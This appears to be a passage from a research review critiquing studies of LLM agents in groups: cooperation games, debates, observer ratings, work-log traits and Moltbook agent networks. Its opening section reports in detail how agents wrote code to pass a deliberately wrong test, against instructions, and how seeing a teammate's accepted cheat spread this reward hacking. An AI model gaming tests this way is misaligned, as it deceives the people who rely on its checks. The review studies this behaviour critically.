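The biggest difference between solo and group behaviour appears in a study of reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer.

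Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could open a file with their teammates' code from the previous round, which the software had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These figures overstate the teammate's influence. Agents cheat more on some problems than on others, and on those problems the file was also more likely to contain a cheat already. The team instructions also included a sentence that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents in teams with an empty file and without this sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

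Vaid avoided the problem of uneven temptation by planting the files, so that the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For Luna, the rise from 44% to 96% is a better estimate of the effect of seeing a cheat than the rise from 7% to 94%, and it is still very large. Planted files also remove the dependence between agents, because each agent reads a fixed text and influences no other agent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

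It is less clear how much of the effect is social. When the file presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when it presented the cheat as a teammate's. Most agents also copied a cheat that was marked as rejected. A working example therefore seems to account for much of the copying, whoever wrote it. Approval also matters, since adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

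Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat later, but this effect mostly disappeared once the text that caused it was gone. When these agents moved on to a new problem with an empty file, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had seen none.

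Cheating also depended on the task. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread on the first problem. There, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The solo cheating rate of 7% and a team's rate on a single problem are therefore both poor guides to how a team will behave.

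### Predicting teamwork from economic games

Economic games might be an inexpensive way to test models for cooperation before building a team. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open models play six such games. Ten copies of the same model played each game, in two groups of five. In the weakest-link game, players choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort. In the common-pool game, players take tokens from a shared pool, and whatever remains is tripled and split equally. A variant lets players pay to fine members of their own group.

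The same models then worked in four research teams of two or three agents. The teams analysed a dataset, built and evaluated a model, and wrote a report, all from one shared budget. GPT-5.4-mini graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. The analysis controls for model size, whether the model is a reasoning version, and benchmark scores in instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics.

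The next table shows how much a report's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes when a model's game score is one standard deviation higher:

| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in the weakest-link game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Payments to avert a shared disaster | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Withdrawals in the O-Ring game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
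| Tokens taken from the common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Tokens taken when players can fine each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Payments to one's own group's fund | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

In the paper's analysis, all of these associations except the +0.043 remain statistically distinguishable from zero after the controls. Models that contributed more to their group's fund wrote less accurate and less complete reports, while models that took more from the common pool wrote less accurate but higher-quality reports, so the associations don't show that cooperative models make better teams.

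Only the O-Ring game has a sizeable association in the same direction for all three outcomes, and the meaning of that association is ambiguous. Each worker withdraws up to ten units from a shared pool of 200 to raise the quality of their own work, which equals their withdrawal divided by ten. A team's output is 1,000 times the fraction of the pool that remains, times the product of its members' qualities. Both teams must reach 50 for anyone to earn the reward. If everyone withdraws 5, each team's output is 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.5⁵, or about 23, and nobody earns the reward. If everyone withdraws 6, each team's output is about 54, which is above the threshold.

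Withdrawing less than 6 leaves the work to others, and withdrawing more is wasteful. Average withdrawal can't distinguish a diligent model from a greedy one. The paper's abstract attributes success to investing in team production, but its results section attributes it to "resource conservation", even though investing in production means withdrawing more.

The coefficients for the two common-pool games are probably large because the games have nearly the same rules. A model is likely to take similar amounts in both, and the regression estimates then depend on the small differences between them, which makes them unstable. Kumar and colleagues also fitted the game scores first, so that the report grades couldn't influence them, and the coefficients for quality shrank from +0.651 to +0.418 and from −0.520 to −0.261. The O-Ring results changed much less.

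The intervals around all these estimates are also too narrow. The analysis has 3,473 observations, but a model's game scores are the same in all of its roughly 85 conditions, and the equation for the report scores has no separate error term for each model. If the unexplained part of the report scores correlated at only 0.1 between conditions that use the same model, the design effect formula would make the intervals about three times as wide. The O-Ring result for completeness would still be distinguishable from zero, but the weakest-link result for accuracy would not. With 11 characteristics per model and only 41 models, some associations may also come from quirks of this set of models. A better test would be to predict the results of models left out of the analysis.

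Kumar and colleagues claim a predictive association, not a causal one, and one of their experiments supports this caution. Prompts that told agents to consider what others were thinking made play in the games slightly more cooperative. In the research teams, the same kind of prompt improved completeness but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. Testing how well each model writes such a report alone would also help, because if the game scores predicted solo performance equally well, they would be measuring something other than teamwork.

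### A fixed rule or a response to the stakes

A game score can also mislead because different strategies can produce the same moves. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, everyone loses it with probability p.

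A fair share is 20 units per player. If everyone pays it, each player keeps 20, and if nobody pays, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average. These amounts are equal at p = 0.5, so a group maximises its average earnings by paying nothing when the risk p is below 0.5 and 20 each when it is above. When p is 0.9, a model that adjusts its payments to the risk and a model that pays 2 in every round whatever happens will both pay 20. Groups made up of six copies of either model will therefore look equally cooperative and succeed equally often.

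Huynh and colleagues separated these explanations by changing the risk. They also tried a more neutral prompt with an added sentence saying that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average total that each player paid:

| Model | Usual prompt, risk 10% or 90% | Usual prompt, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, risk 10% | Goal stated, risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
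| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the usual prompt, four of the five models paid even when there was nothing to prevent. Neither caution nor concern for others can explain this, because the payment helps nobody. Paying 20 at a risk of 10% is weaker evidence of a fixed rule, since a very cautious player might accept a certain loss to rule out a disaster. When the goal was stated, only Luna moved from a low payment at low risk to a fair share at high risk. Several models also ranked the options correctly when asked in separate calls, so their answers again differed from their behaviour.

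In another test, each model played with five scripted partners that always paid 4 units. The partners reached the target without the model's help, and anything it paid after that was wasted. Grok still paid 16.2 units per game after the outcome was settled and Qwen paid 8.1, while Gemini and Luna paid nothing. The prompt didn't display the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of these payments.

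A model's results with its own copies also did not carry over to mixed groups, where success depended on how the members' habits combined. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target every time. When a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, mostly because Qwen tends to pay nothing in the last round and Gemini pays exactly its share, so nothing covers the shortfall. Claude Haiku agents pay a little more than they need to, and their groups usually still reached the target with a Qwen agent.

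Kumar and colleagues also used a version of this game, but only at a 50% risk, so their payment score cannot show whether a model would pay less if there were no risk.

### Withholding help and failing to ask

Poor teamwork is as hard to interpret as good teamwork. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) created a setting in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of a model work on tasks that require information held by other copies. They can request and send as much information as they like, and they are told to maximise the group's total revenue. Agents on OpenAI's o3 still completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asks, answers and submits.

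The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the agents mainly have to send what others ask for. With automatic replies, they only have to ask and submit. The figures are percentages of the simple program's output:

| Model | Nothing automated | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
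| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |

The first two models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both do badly in the normal setting. Agents on o3 ask well but reply badly, and agents on Gemini do the reverse. A bonus for sharing might help o3 but would probably do little for Gemini.

The o3-mini result calls for some caution because automatic requests should make the work easier, yet the model's output fell from 50% to 17%. Perhaps receiving so many requests changes how its agents behave. If so, the test doesn't measure how willing they are to help under normal conditions. Yadav and colleagues also found almost no correlation between general capability and team output (r = 0.16), but with only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

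*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's actions, written reasoning and messages separately in 24 games to find differences that the cooperation rate alone would hide. For example, an agent may cooperate for several rounds only to exploit the trust it has gained. The paper also summarises the results in Big Five terms, but describes these as an aid to interpretation, not a claim that agents have human personalities. Written reasoning is weaker evidence than a change in the game, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its move.

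### What changes in larger groups

Most of these experiments use between two and sixteen agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reached groups of 256 by having models write strategies in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini were told to be either selfish or public-spirited, and each described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The programs played 20-round games in which each player saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

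Group size can change the outcome even if the strategies stay the same. In a game about a shared resource, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of selfish and public-spirited ones. In groups of 64, even groups made up entirely of its public-spirited strategies achieved only about half of the possible welfare. Claude's and GPT's public-spirited strategies did well at every size, so a test with four agents would have favoured Gemini despite its poor results in larger groups.

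Willis and colleagues also simulated users who copy the model and instructions of others with higher earnings. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the groups achieved these shares of the possible welfare:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% |

The public goods game shows why large groups do worse. Each unit a player contributes is doubled and divided equally among all n players, so the contributor gets back 2/n of a unit. A player who contributes one unit therefore loses half a unit in a group of four and 0.97 of a unit in a group of 64. Large groups are also less likely to consist only of public-spirited players. If half the population is public-spirited, one in 16 groups of four has no selfish member, but practically no group of 64 does. Small cooperative groups can therefore earn more than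 others and attract imitators.

These strategies couldn't talk, persuade or change their own rules, so the results don't show how conversation affects behaviour in a large group. Group size also may not matter when it doesn't affect the payoffs. In Vaid's experiments, agents with an empty file almost never cheated in teams of 7 (0 of 155) or 256 (2 of 159).

### Measuring agreement in a debate

Debates have no payoffs or test results to record, so researchers extract their measures from the text. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) staged 362 debates on controversial topics between two agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. One agent played an "evidence-driven analyst", the other played a "values-focused ethicist", and a third agent moderated. Reza reports a strong natural tendency towards consensus, based on the similarity of the agents' final statements.

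As in Ko and Geiping's debates, software converts each statement into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Texts that point in the same direction score 1, whatever their length. The average score was 0.880 after three rounds of debate and 0.892 after seven.

Two texts can be similar because they share a topic. The sentences "The city should close the airport" and "The city should not close the airport" recommend opposite things, but their similarity is 8 / √(8 × 9), or 0.94, when each is represented by its word counts. Modern embeddings capture more than shared words, but they still depend heavily on topic. In a debate about film critics that Reza presents as an example of polarisation, the final similarity was 0.77.

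A similarity score of 0.88 means little unless we know how opposing statements score on the same scale. Reza could have had agents write one statement for and one against each of the 362 topics, and measured how similar the two were. If they averaged 0.85, a score of 0.88 would be hardly any evidence that the debates led to consensus. Reza also didn't tell the agents to take opposite sides, so some pairs may have agreed from the start.

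The measure responds to some differences. When two agents on a larger model played contrarians, many debates ended with scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and a moderator told to build consensus raised the scores. But a moderator who keeps asking for common ground may also lead both agents to use the same phrases. To establish agreement, researchers could ask each agent privately, before and after the debate, which policy it would choose. They would need to word the question both ways, so that a tendency to say yes isn't mistaken for agreement.

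The agents also rated their own confidence, empathy and mental effort, and Reza treats these ratings as stable "psychometric profiles". The analyst reported more effort than the ethicist in both short and long debates, which Reza takes to mean that the analyst persona triggered more intensive computation. However, a model like Llama does nearly the same amount of computation for each word it generates, so extra work would have to appear as extra text, which researchers could count. A simpler explanation is that the analyst reported more effort because its persona is a character who weighs evidence, and such a character sounds hard-working.

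Reza found no change in the self-ratings when the consensus-building moderator took over, and concluded that the moderator changed the debate without changing how the agents reason. But the ratings would also have stayed the same if they reflected only the persona, which was the same under both moderators. Reza acknowledged that self-reports are not direct measures of cognitive states and may come from pattern-matching. Confidence ratings would be easier to trust if they were higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, which can only be tested on questions with known answers. Valid effort ratings should rise when the question gets harder and the persona stays the same.

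## Ratings by other models and records of agents at work

If an agent's ratings of itself mainly reflect its persona, a researcher can instead have another model rate it, or use software to count its actions in the records of its work. Psychologists use both approaches with people, and call a rating by someone who knows the person, such as a friend or colleague, an informant report.

### Fifteen observers for each agent

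*Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025) adapted informant reports to agents. Huang and Hadfi created 100 GPT-4o subjects, each with a name, an age, a gender and a level from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait. The prompt expressed these levels as adjectives, such as "timid, silent, unsociable" for low extraversion. Each subject had 15 GPT-4o observers with no assigned personality: five relatives, five friends and five people from work.

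For each pair, a model invented the exact relationship and five everyday scenes. The two agents acted out each scene, with the observer speaking first. The observer then rated the subject on the 50-item IPIP questionnaire with the five conversations in its prompt, and the researchers averaged the 15 sets of ratings. They also collected a small set of human ratings based on the conversations. These are the rank correlations for four of the traits:

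| | Openness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports and assigned levels | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Observers and assigned levels | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Self-reports and human ratings | −0.25 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Observers and human ratings | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

The self-reports reproduced the assigned levels almost perfectly, but the observers agreed more closely with the human raters on three of these traits. The self-reports agreed slightly more closely on extraversion and conscientiousness. The observers had an advantage because they judged the conversations, as the human raters did, while the subjects rated themselves with only their persona in the prompt. A subject that could see its own conversations might have come closer to the human ratings.

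Adding observers helped until there were about five to seven. Huang and Hadfi compare this number with the size of a person's innermost circle of friends, but averaging ratings produces such a plateau anyway. If any two observers' ratings correlate at 0.5, the formula for alpha gives a reliability of 0.83 for the average of five observers, 0.88 for seven and 0.94 for fifteen. Each extra observer also added five conversations, so some of the improvement may come from seeing more of the subject's behaviour rather than from another point of view.

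Averaging removes only the errors that differ between observers. Suppose that all observers share an error with standard deviation s, and each adds an independent error with standard deviation e. For n observers, the error of the average is:

error = √(s² + e² / n)

With s at 0.5 and e at 1, the error falls from 1.12 points for one observer to 0.63 for seven and 0.56 for fifteen, but it cannot fall below 0.5. Observers that run on one model probably share many errors, so they can agree closely and all be wrong. Using different models, like the three that rated the ADHD personas of Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, reduces this risk, though different models can share errors too.

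Agreeableness may be an example of a shared error. Observers rated subjects 0.91 points higher on this trait than the subjects rated themselves, a gap of more than one standard deviation. When close acquaintances rate people, their ratings differ from the people's self-ratings by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation on any trait. Huang and Hadfi suspect that training has biased the self-reports. Other possible explanations are that subjects told to be unkind still talked politely, or that GPT-4o rates its own style leniently. The average human rating could settle this, but the correlation of 0.85 between observer and human ratings can't, because it would be the same if every observer's rating were a point too high.

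Observers from work also rated subjects as more conscientious than relatives and friends did. Because the scenes varied with the relationship, the subjects may have behaved more conscientiously at work. Having the "colleagues" rate the family conversations would show whether the difference came from the subjects' behaviour or from the observers' relationship to them.

### Judges who can see the group

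A model that rates one member of a group usually sees what the other members said. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested whether this changes the rating. The judges rated factual accuracy, not personality, so the test could use questions with known answers.

Four small open models answered each question in one to three sentences and then answered it again. Before the second answer, some of them saw statements from six simulated people with names, who were all right, all wrong or evenly divided. The statements came from the benchmark's answer options. Judges then rated the second answer twice on a scale of 1 to 5, once with the six statements in view and once without.

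The statements changed the answers. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, a classifier put the models' support for a particular wrong claim at 14.2% without statements, 9.0% after six correct ones and 32.6% after six wrong ones. The statements also changed the ratings of identical answers, but the direction varied by judge. Mistral 7B gave higher ratings after correct statements and lower ratings after wrong ones. Gemma, Llama and two GPT models did the opposite, and Qwen's ratings hardly changed on this benchmark. The analysis doesn't account for whether an answer agreed with the statements, so it can't show whether a wrong majority persuaded the judges that gave higher ratings after wrong statements or made the answer look good by comparison.

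Even without the statements, the four open judges agreed only weakly. Krippendorff's alpha, an index of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.235. The judges also had trouble with answers that the benchmark itself lists as correct or wrong:

| | Average rating of correct answers | Average rating of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge doesn't know the correct answer | 3.91 | 2.32 |
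| Judge knows the correct answer | 4.90 | 1.60 |

Personality has no such answer key, so a poor judge is harder to detect. The trait level assigned to an agent is a weak substitute because the agent may not behave according to its persona.

Letting a judge see peers' statements is a particular problem in experiments that compare interacting agents with isolated ones. If the judge rates interacting agents from shared transcripts and isolated agents from private writing, it sees peers' statements in only one condition, and a difference in rated agreeableness could come entirely from the judge. Showing the judge only the agent's own words avoids this, but a reply such as "I agree with that" is hard to interpret without the preceding turn. Guerra and colleagues recommend comparing ratings made with and without the peers' statements and reporting each judge's ratings separately.

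### Inkblots and unfinished sentences

The test in *GenPT* is indirect in another way, because it hides its purpose from the agent. It is based on projective tests, in which a psychologist shows someone an ambiguous picture and interprets the response. The researchers generated new pictures so that none would be in a model's training data. Each agent tells stories about eight scenes, describes ten inkblots and completes 20 sentences, such as one about what it feels its father is always like. A scoring model rates the responses, for example on self-esteem, then converts the ratings into Big Five levels or into a risk level from 0 to 3 for depression or suicide.

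The test used 15 anime characters with trait labels from a fan database, and 15 simulated people with known risk levels. Three small models did the scoring, all from the same responses:

| Correct results | Questionnaire | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Intern-S1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five levels | 37% | 33% | 24% | 29% |
| Depression risk | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Suicide risk | 3 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

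The paper concludes that projective tests work better for mental health risks, while questionnaires still work better for personality. But none of these results is clearly better than guessing. Random guessing among four risk levels would be right for about four people out of 15 on average, and would be right for six or more about one time in seven.

*GenPT* also reports that its results are less biased towards healthy answers. When the prompt described a job interview or a confidential counselling session, 71% and 88% of the changes in the suicide questionnaire's answers, respectively, were in the healthy direction. The projective results showed no such consistent shift. However, random results would not show one either, and the projective results had almost nothing in common with those from the neutral prompt. Cohen's kappa, another index of agreement corrected for chance, was between −0.42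 and 0.05 for the two risks.

In another experiment, the agents took the test after a counselling conversation that should have lowered their depression. The average risk level changed by 0.80 when Qwen3-8B scored the test, but didn't change when Phi-4-mini scored it. An indirect test may prevent the agent from managing its answers, but the result then depends heavily on the scoring model.

### Traits in work records

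Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used a method they call A-B-D ("Agent Behavioral-Data") to look for traits in what agents do at work. They collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 public benchmarks. A trajectory is a step-by-step log of an agent attempting a task, such as fixing software or searching the web. They removed unsuitable logs and kept at most 30 for each combination of model, task and harness (the program that connects a model to its tools). This left 27,803 logs from 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses.

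A model labelled every step with behaviours such as planning, reasoning or executing. The researchers calculated 211 features from these labels, such as how often planning follows an evaluation. A word-counting program added 107 more, such as the share of words like "we". The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each task and harness raised or lowered each feature, and subtracted these effects.

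A feature could still reflect a few odd logs or a single kind of task, so the remaining 318 features went through three filters:

| Filter | Calculation | Minimum | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | split a model's logs for one task into random halves, correlate the halves' averages across models and tasks (r), then take 2r / (1 + r) | 0.70 | 179 |
| Consistency across tasks | correlate the models' averages on one task with those on another, then average over all pairs of tasks | 0.30 | 118 |
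| Discrimination between models | ICC, the share of variance that lies between models | 0.10 | 79 |

The last threshold, an ICC of 0.10, is low. At that value, 90% of a feature's variance comes from differences between logs of the same model. By the formula for alpha, the average of 30 logs then has a reliability of 0.77, while a single log has a reliability of only 0.10. Such a feature can characterise a model over many runs, but it gives little information about one agent in one simulation.

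Factor analysis reduced the 79 features to six factors, the first two based on behaviour and the others on wording:

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | states its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
| Deliberate | analyses what it has seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Talkative | writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Codex |
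| Responsible | uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3.6 27B |
| Energetic | narrates its own checks, with words such as "great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | GPT-5.6 |
| Absolutist | uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.6 |

Eighty models are few for a factor analysis of 79 features. It helps that Zhao and colleagues analysed the 31 behavioural and 48 wording features separately. However, many of the models belong to the same families, so they are not really independent. When the researchers left out each kind of task in turn, the two behavioural factors reappeared every time, while the absolutist factor was the least stable. The behavioural factors therefore don't depend on any one kind of task, but they could still depend on which models were in the sample.

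Some of the features also overlap by construction. The planful factor includes the share of planning in the early, middle and late parts of a log, and how often planning follows several other behaviours. A model that plans a lot will score high on all of them, so a planning factor was almost certain to appear. The labels behind the factor are also uncertain. On 56 steps that a person also labelled, kappa was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, and the labelling model found planning in twice as many steps as the person did.

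Almost all OpenAI models scored below average on planning. The logs include an agent's reasoning where it is available, but OpenAI doesn't publish the full reasoning of its reasoning models, so some of their plans may be missing. Missing reasoning can't fully explain the low scores, because GPT-4.1, which has no hidden reasoning, also scored low.

The logs come from benchmarks, although the paper describes its data as "in the wild", and just over half of the final sample comes from two collections of Terminal-Bench runs. More planful models also solved more tasks (r = 0.38), which the paper takes as evidence that planning helps. But newer models also plan more, so the better results could come from other improvements in those models.

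### Work records and the Big Five

Zhao and colleagues compared the factors with the models' Big Five self-reports. Extraversion correlated at 0.07 (p = 0.58) with the energetic factor, which they consider its conceptual match. Conscientiousness correlated with planfulness at 0.12. The strongest correlation among the matched pairs, between agreeableness and the responsible factor, was 0.20 in size but in the wrong direction. In people, according to the paper, self-reported traits correlate with matching behaviour at around 0.30.

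The p-values imply that about 65 models entered this comparison. With that many models, the 95% interval for extraversion is about −0.18 to 0.31, which only just includes a correlation as large as the human one. The behaviours also match the traits only loosely, since writing "let me check" before every command is not an obvious sign of extraversion, and an extraverted person might fix software in silence. The weak correlations are therefore less direct evidence of a gap between self-report and behaviour than experiments in which the questionnaire names the behaviour. They also can't show which measure is at fault, because self-reports from models without a persona contain a lot of response bias.

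The study excluded 2,162 logs with more than one agent because these logs merged the agents' separate threads. Its factors therefore describe agents working alone or with a user. They don't show whether a planful model still makes plans when a teammate already has a plan.

### Thirteen agents on a social network

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, records how agents interact with each other. Agents write posts, comment, vote and join communities, much as people do on Reddit. Many run on OpenClaw, software that keeps an agent active over long periods and stores its personality, rules and memories in text files.

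Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, put 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. One had the default settings. The others differed from it in their personality file, their model, or their rules and memory. The software woke each agent every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions in all. The table shows the average number of words per post or comment:

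| What varied | Average length |
|---|---|
| Nothing (default settings) | 92 |
| Personality file | Oracle 9, Mirror 84, Contrarian 122, Explainer 261 |
| Model | GPT-5.4 96, Qwen 3.6 Plus 144, Claude Sonnet 4.6 191, Claude Opus 4.7 216 |
| Rules and memory | Drifter 66, Sentinel 85, Maverick 89, Ghost 93 |

The personality file made the biggest difference. Contrarian also used about three times as many phrases of disagreement per sentence as the default agent. These results mostly show that the agents followed instructions, since the researchers had told Oracle to speak rarely and Contrarian to argue. The range across personality files depends on how extreme the files are, so the table can't show whether personality or model has the larger effect in general.

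With only one agent per setting, it is also unclear how much two identical agents would differ. The most surprising result was that Ghost, which had strict rules and no memory, took part in 11 communities, compared with eight for the default agent. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory forms no habits, but Drifter, which also had no memory, took part in only five.

The comparison between models is also flawed because the agents received different instructions. The message that woke the default agent told it to engage according to its personality file, while the agents with other models were told only to engage with the platform. This may explain some of the difference between them. The study also had no isolated copies of the agents and didn't compare early posts with late ones, so it can't show whether contact changed the agents.

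### Whether contact changes agents

Two studies of the whole site seem to disagree about whether social feedback changes agents' behaviour. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 agents for the site's first month and concluded that social rewards draw them away from their personas. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents ignore feedback and are hardly influenced by those they interact with.

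Both studies converted texts into embeddings with the same software. Feng and colleagues measured the similarity between each agent's persona description and its posts and comments. As a baseline, they paired descriptions with other agents' texts and set a threshold that 5% of these random pairs exceeded. Only 5.8% of posts and 11.0% of comments exceeded this threshold. By this measure, posts matched their author's persona hardly more often than chance. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity fell from 0.509 after one day to 0.476 after seven.

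However, an embedding mostly captures the topic, and a personality can show in any topic. Contrarian could argue about cooking, music or tax and still be in character. A low similarity therefore doesn't show that an agent has abandoned its persona.

To test the effect of rewards, Feng and colleagues split each agent's posts at the one with the most upvotes. Similarity to the persona was lower afterwards for 71% of 9,214 agents, and the average fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But similarity was falling over time anyway, so some drop would be expected at any split point. Splitting the posts at a random point would show how much of the drop is related to upvotes.

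Li and colleagues used a stronger baseline. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, found the average embeddings of the best-rated 30% and the worst-rated 30%, and checked which way the next ten posts moved. With d as the distance between two average embeddings, their measure is:

net progress = [d(next, worst) − d(current, worst)] − [d(next, best) − d(current, best)]

A positive value means that the agent moved towards its popular posts and away from its unpopular ones. The values centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the ratings among the ten posts. Shuffling keeps any change over time but breaks its link with feedback. The before-and-after comparison in *MoltNet* lacks this control.

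Li and colleagues also compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. The later posts were no more similar to that post than the earlier ones, and random posts from the same day gave similar results. This rules out a lasting shift towards the topic of a post the agent commented on, but not other kinds of influence, such as becoming ruder or learning from posts it only read.

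The two sets of numbers are compatible, because agents may drift away from their profile descriptions without moving towards anything that other agents wrote or liked. Feedback was also scarce. In *MoltNet*, half of the agents with a positive total score had five points or fewer, and two thirds of posts received no comments. Rankings of ten posts by votes may often have included ties, which would hide a real response to feedback.

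Some evidence suggests that agents influence each other within a single discussion. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments were hostile when the original post was hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise. However, a divisive topic could make both the post and the comments hostile without one causing the other. Even if the post did provoke the comments, the agents would be reacting to text in the prompt and might be friendly in their next discussion.

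### Human operators, edited files and copied posts

Both studies assume that people only watch. But according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an API key, the password that a program uses to connect to the site, could post on behalf of any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed on the site. Wilson and colleagues also mention a reported data breach in February 2026 that exposed about 1.5 million keys.

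A person who briefly takes over an agent's account can make the agent's personality seem to change. An operator who never writes a post can still edit the agent's personality file or switch its model, and the public site would not show either change. According to Feng and colleagues, *The Moltbook Illusion* uses the timing of posts to separate human influence from autonomous activity. This method is plausible for agents that wake on a fixed schedule, but it can't detect an edited personality file.

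Agents can edit these files too. OpenClaw's default personality file includes an instruction for the agent to read and update its memory files. Wilson and colleagues tried to lock the personality files because earlier agents had rewritten theirs and become hostile. Locking makes the conditions easier to compare, but it also prevents an agent that reads a persuasive post from writing its new opinion into its own file, which is one way contact could have a lasting effect.

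Copied posts can distort measures of persona drift in either direction. In *MoltNet*, 57.2% of all posts were standardised commands for trading a digital token. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. If these posts stayed in the comparison, an agent that started posting them would seem to drift from its persona. An agent that had posted them from the start would seem immune to influence, although it may have been running a simple script.

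Researchers who run their own simulated world can avoid most of these problems. When Alisch and colleagues exchanged agents' memories, for example, they knew which text each agent had received and when.

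## Controls needed before a score is trusted

A researcher who knows exactly which text each agent received can still draw the wrong conclusion from the agents' scores. Ye and colleagues see limited scientific value in studies that only administer a questionnaire and report the result. The protocol below adds the checks such studies leave out, in the order a researcher would need them.

| Step | False conclusion it prevents |
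|---|---|
| 1. Name the subject and the claim | "This model is extraverted", when the persona prompt told it to be |
| 2. Balance forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items | "The agents became more open", when they only agreed with more statements |
| 3. Compare retest noise with random answering | "Its personality changed", when its answers always vary that much |
| 4. Vary wording and item order | "The agent is anxious", when one phrasing produced the score |
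| 5. Question a copy of the agent | "The score predicts behaviour", when answering the questions changed the behaviour |
| 6. Include no-interaction and solo-generation controls | "Its partners changed it", when a second test or its own writing did |
| 7. Analyse by run | "64 agents show the effect", when there were eight independent simulations |
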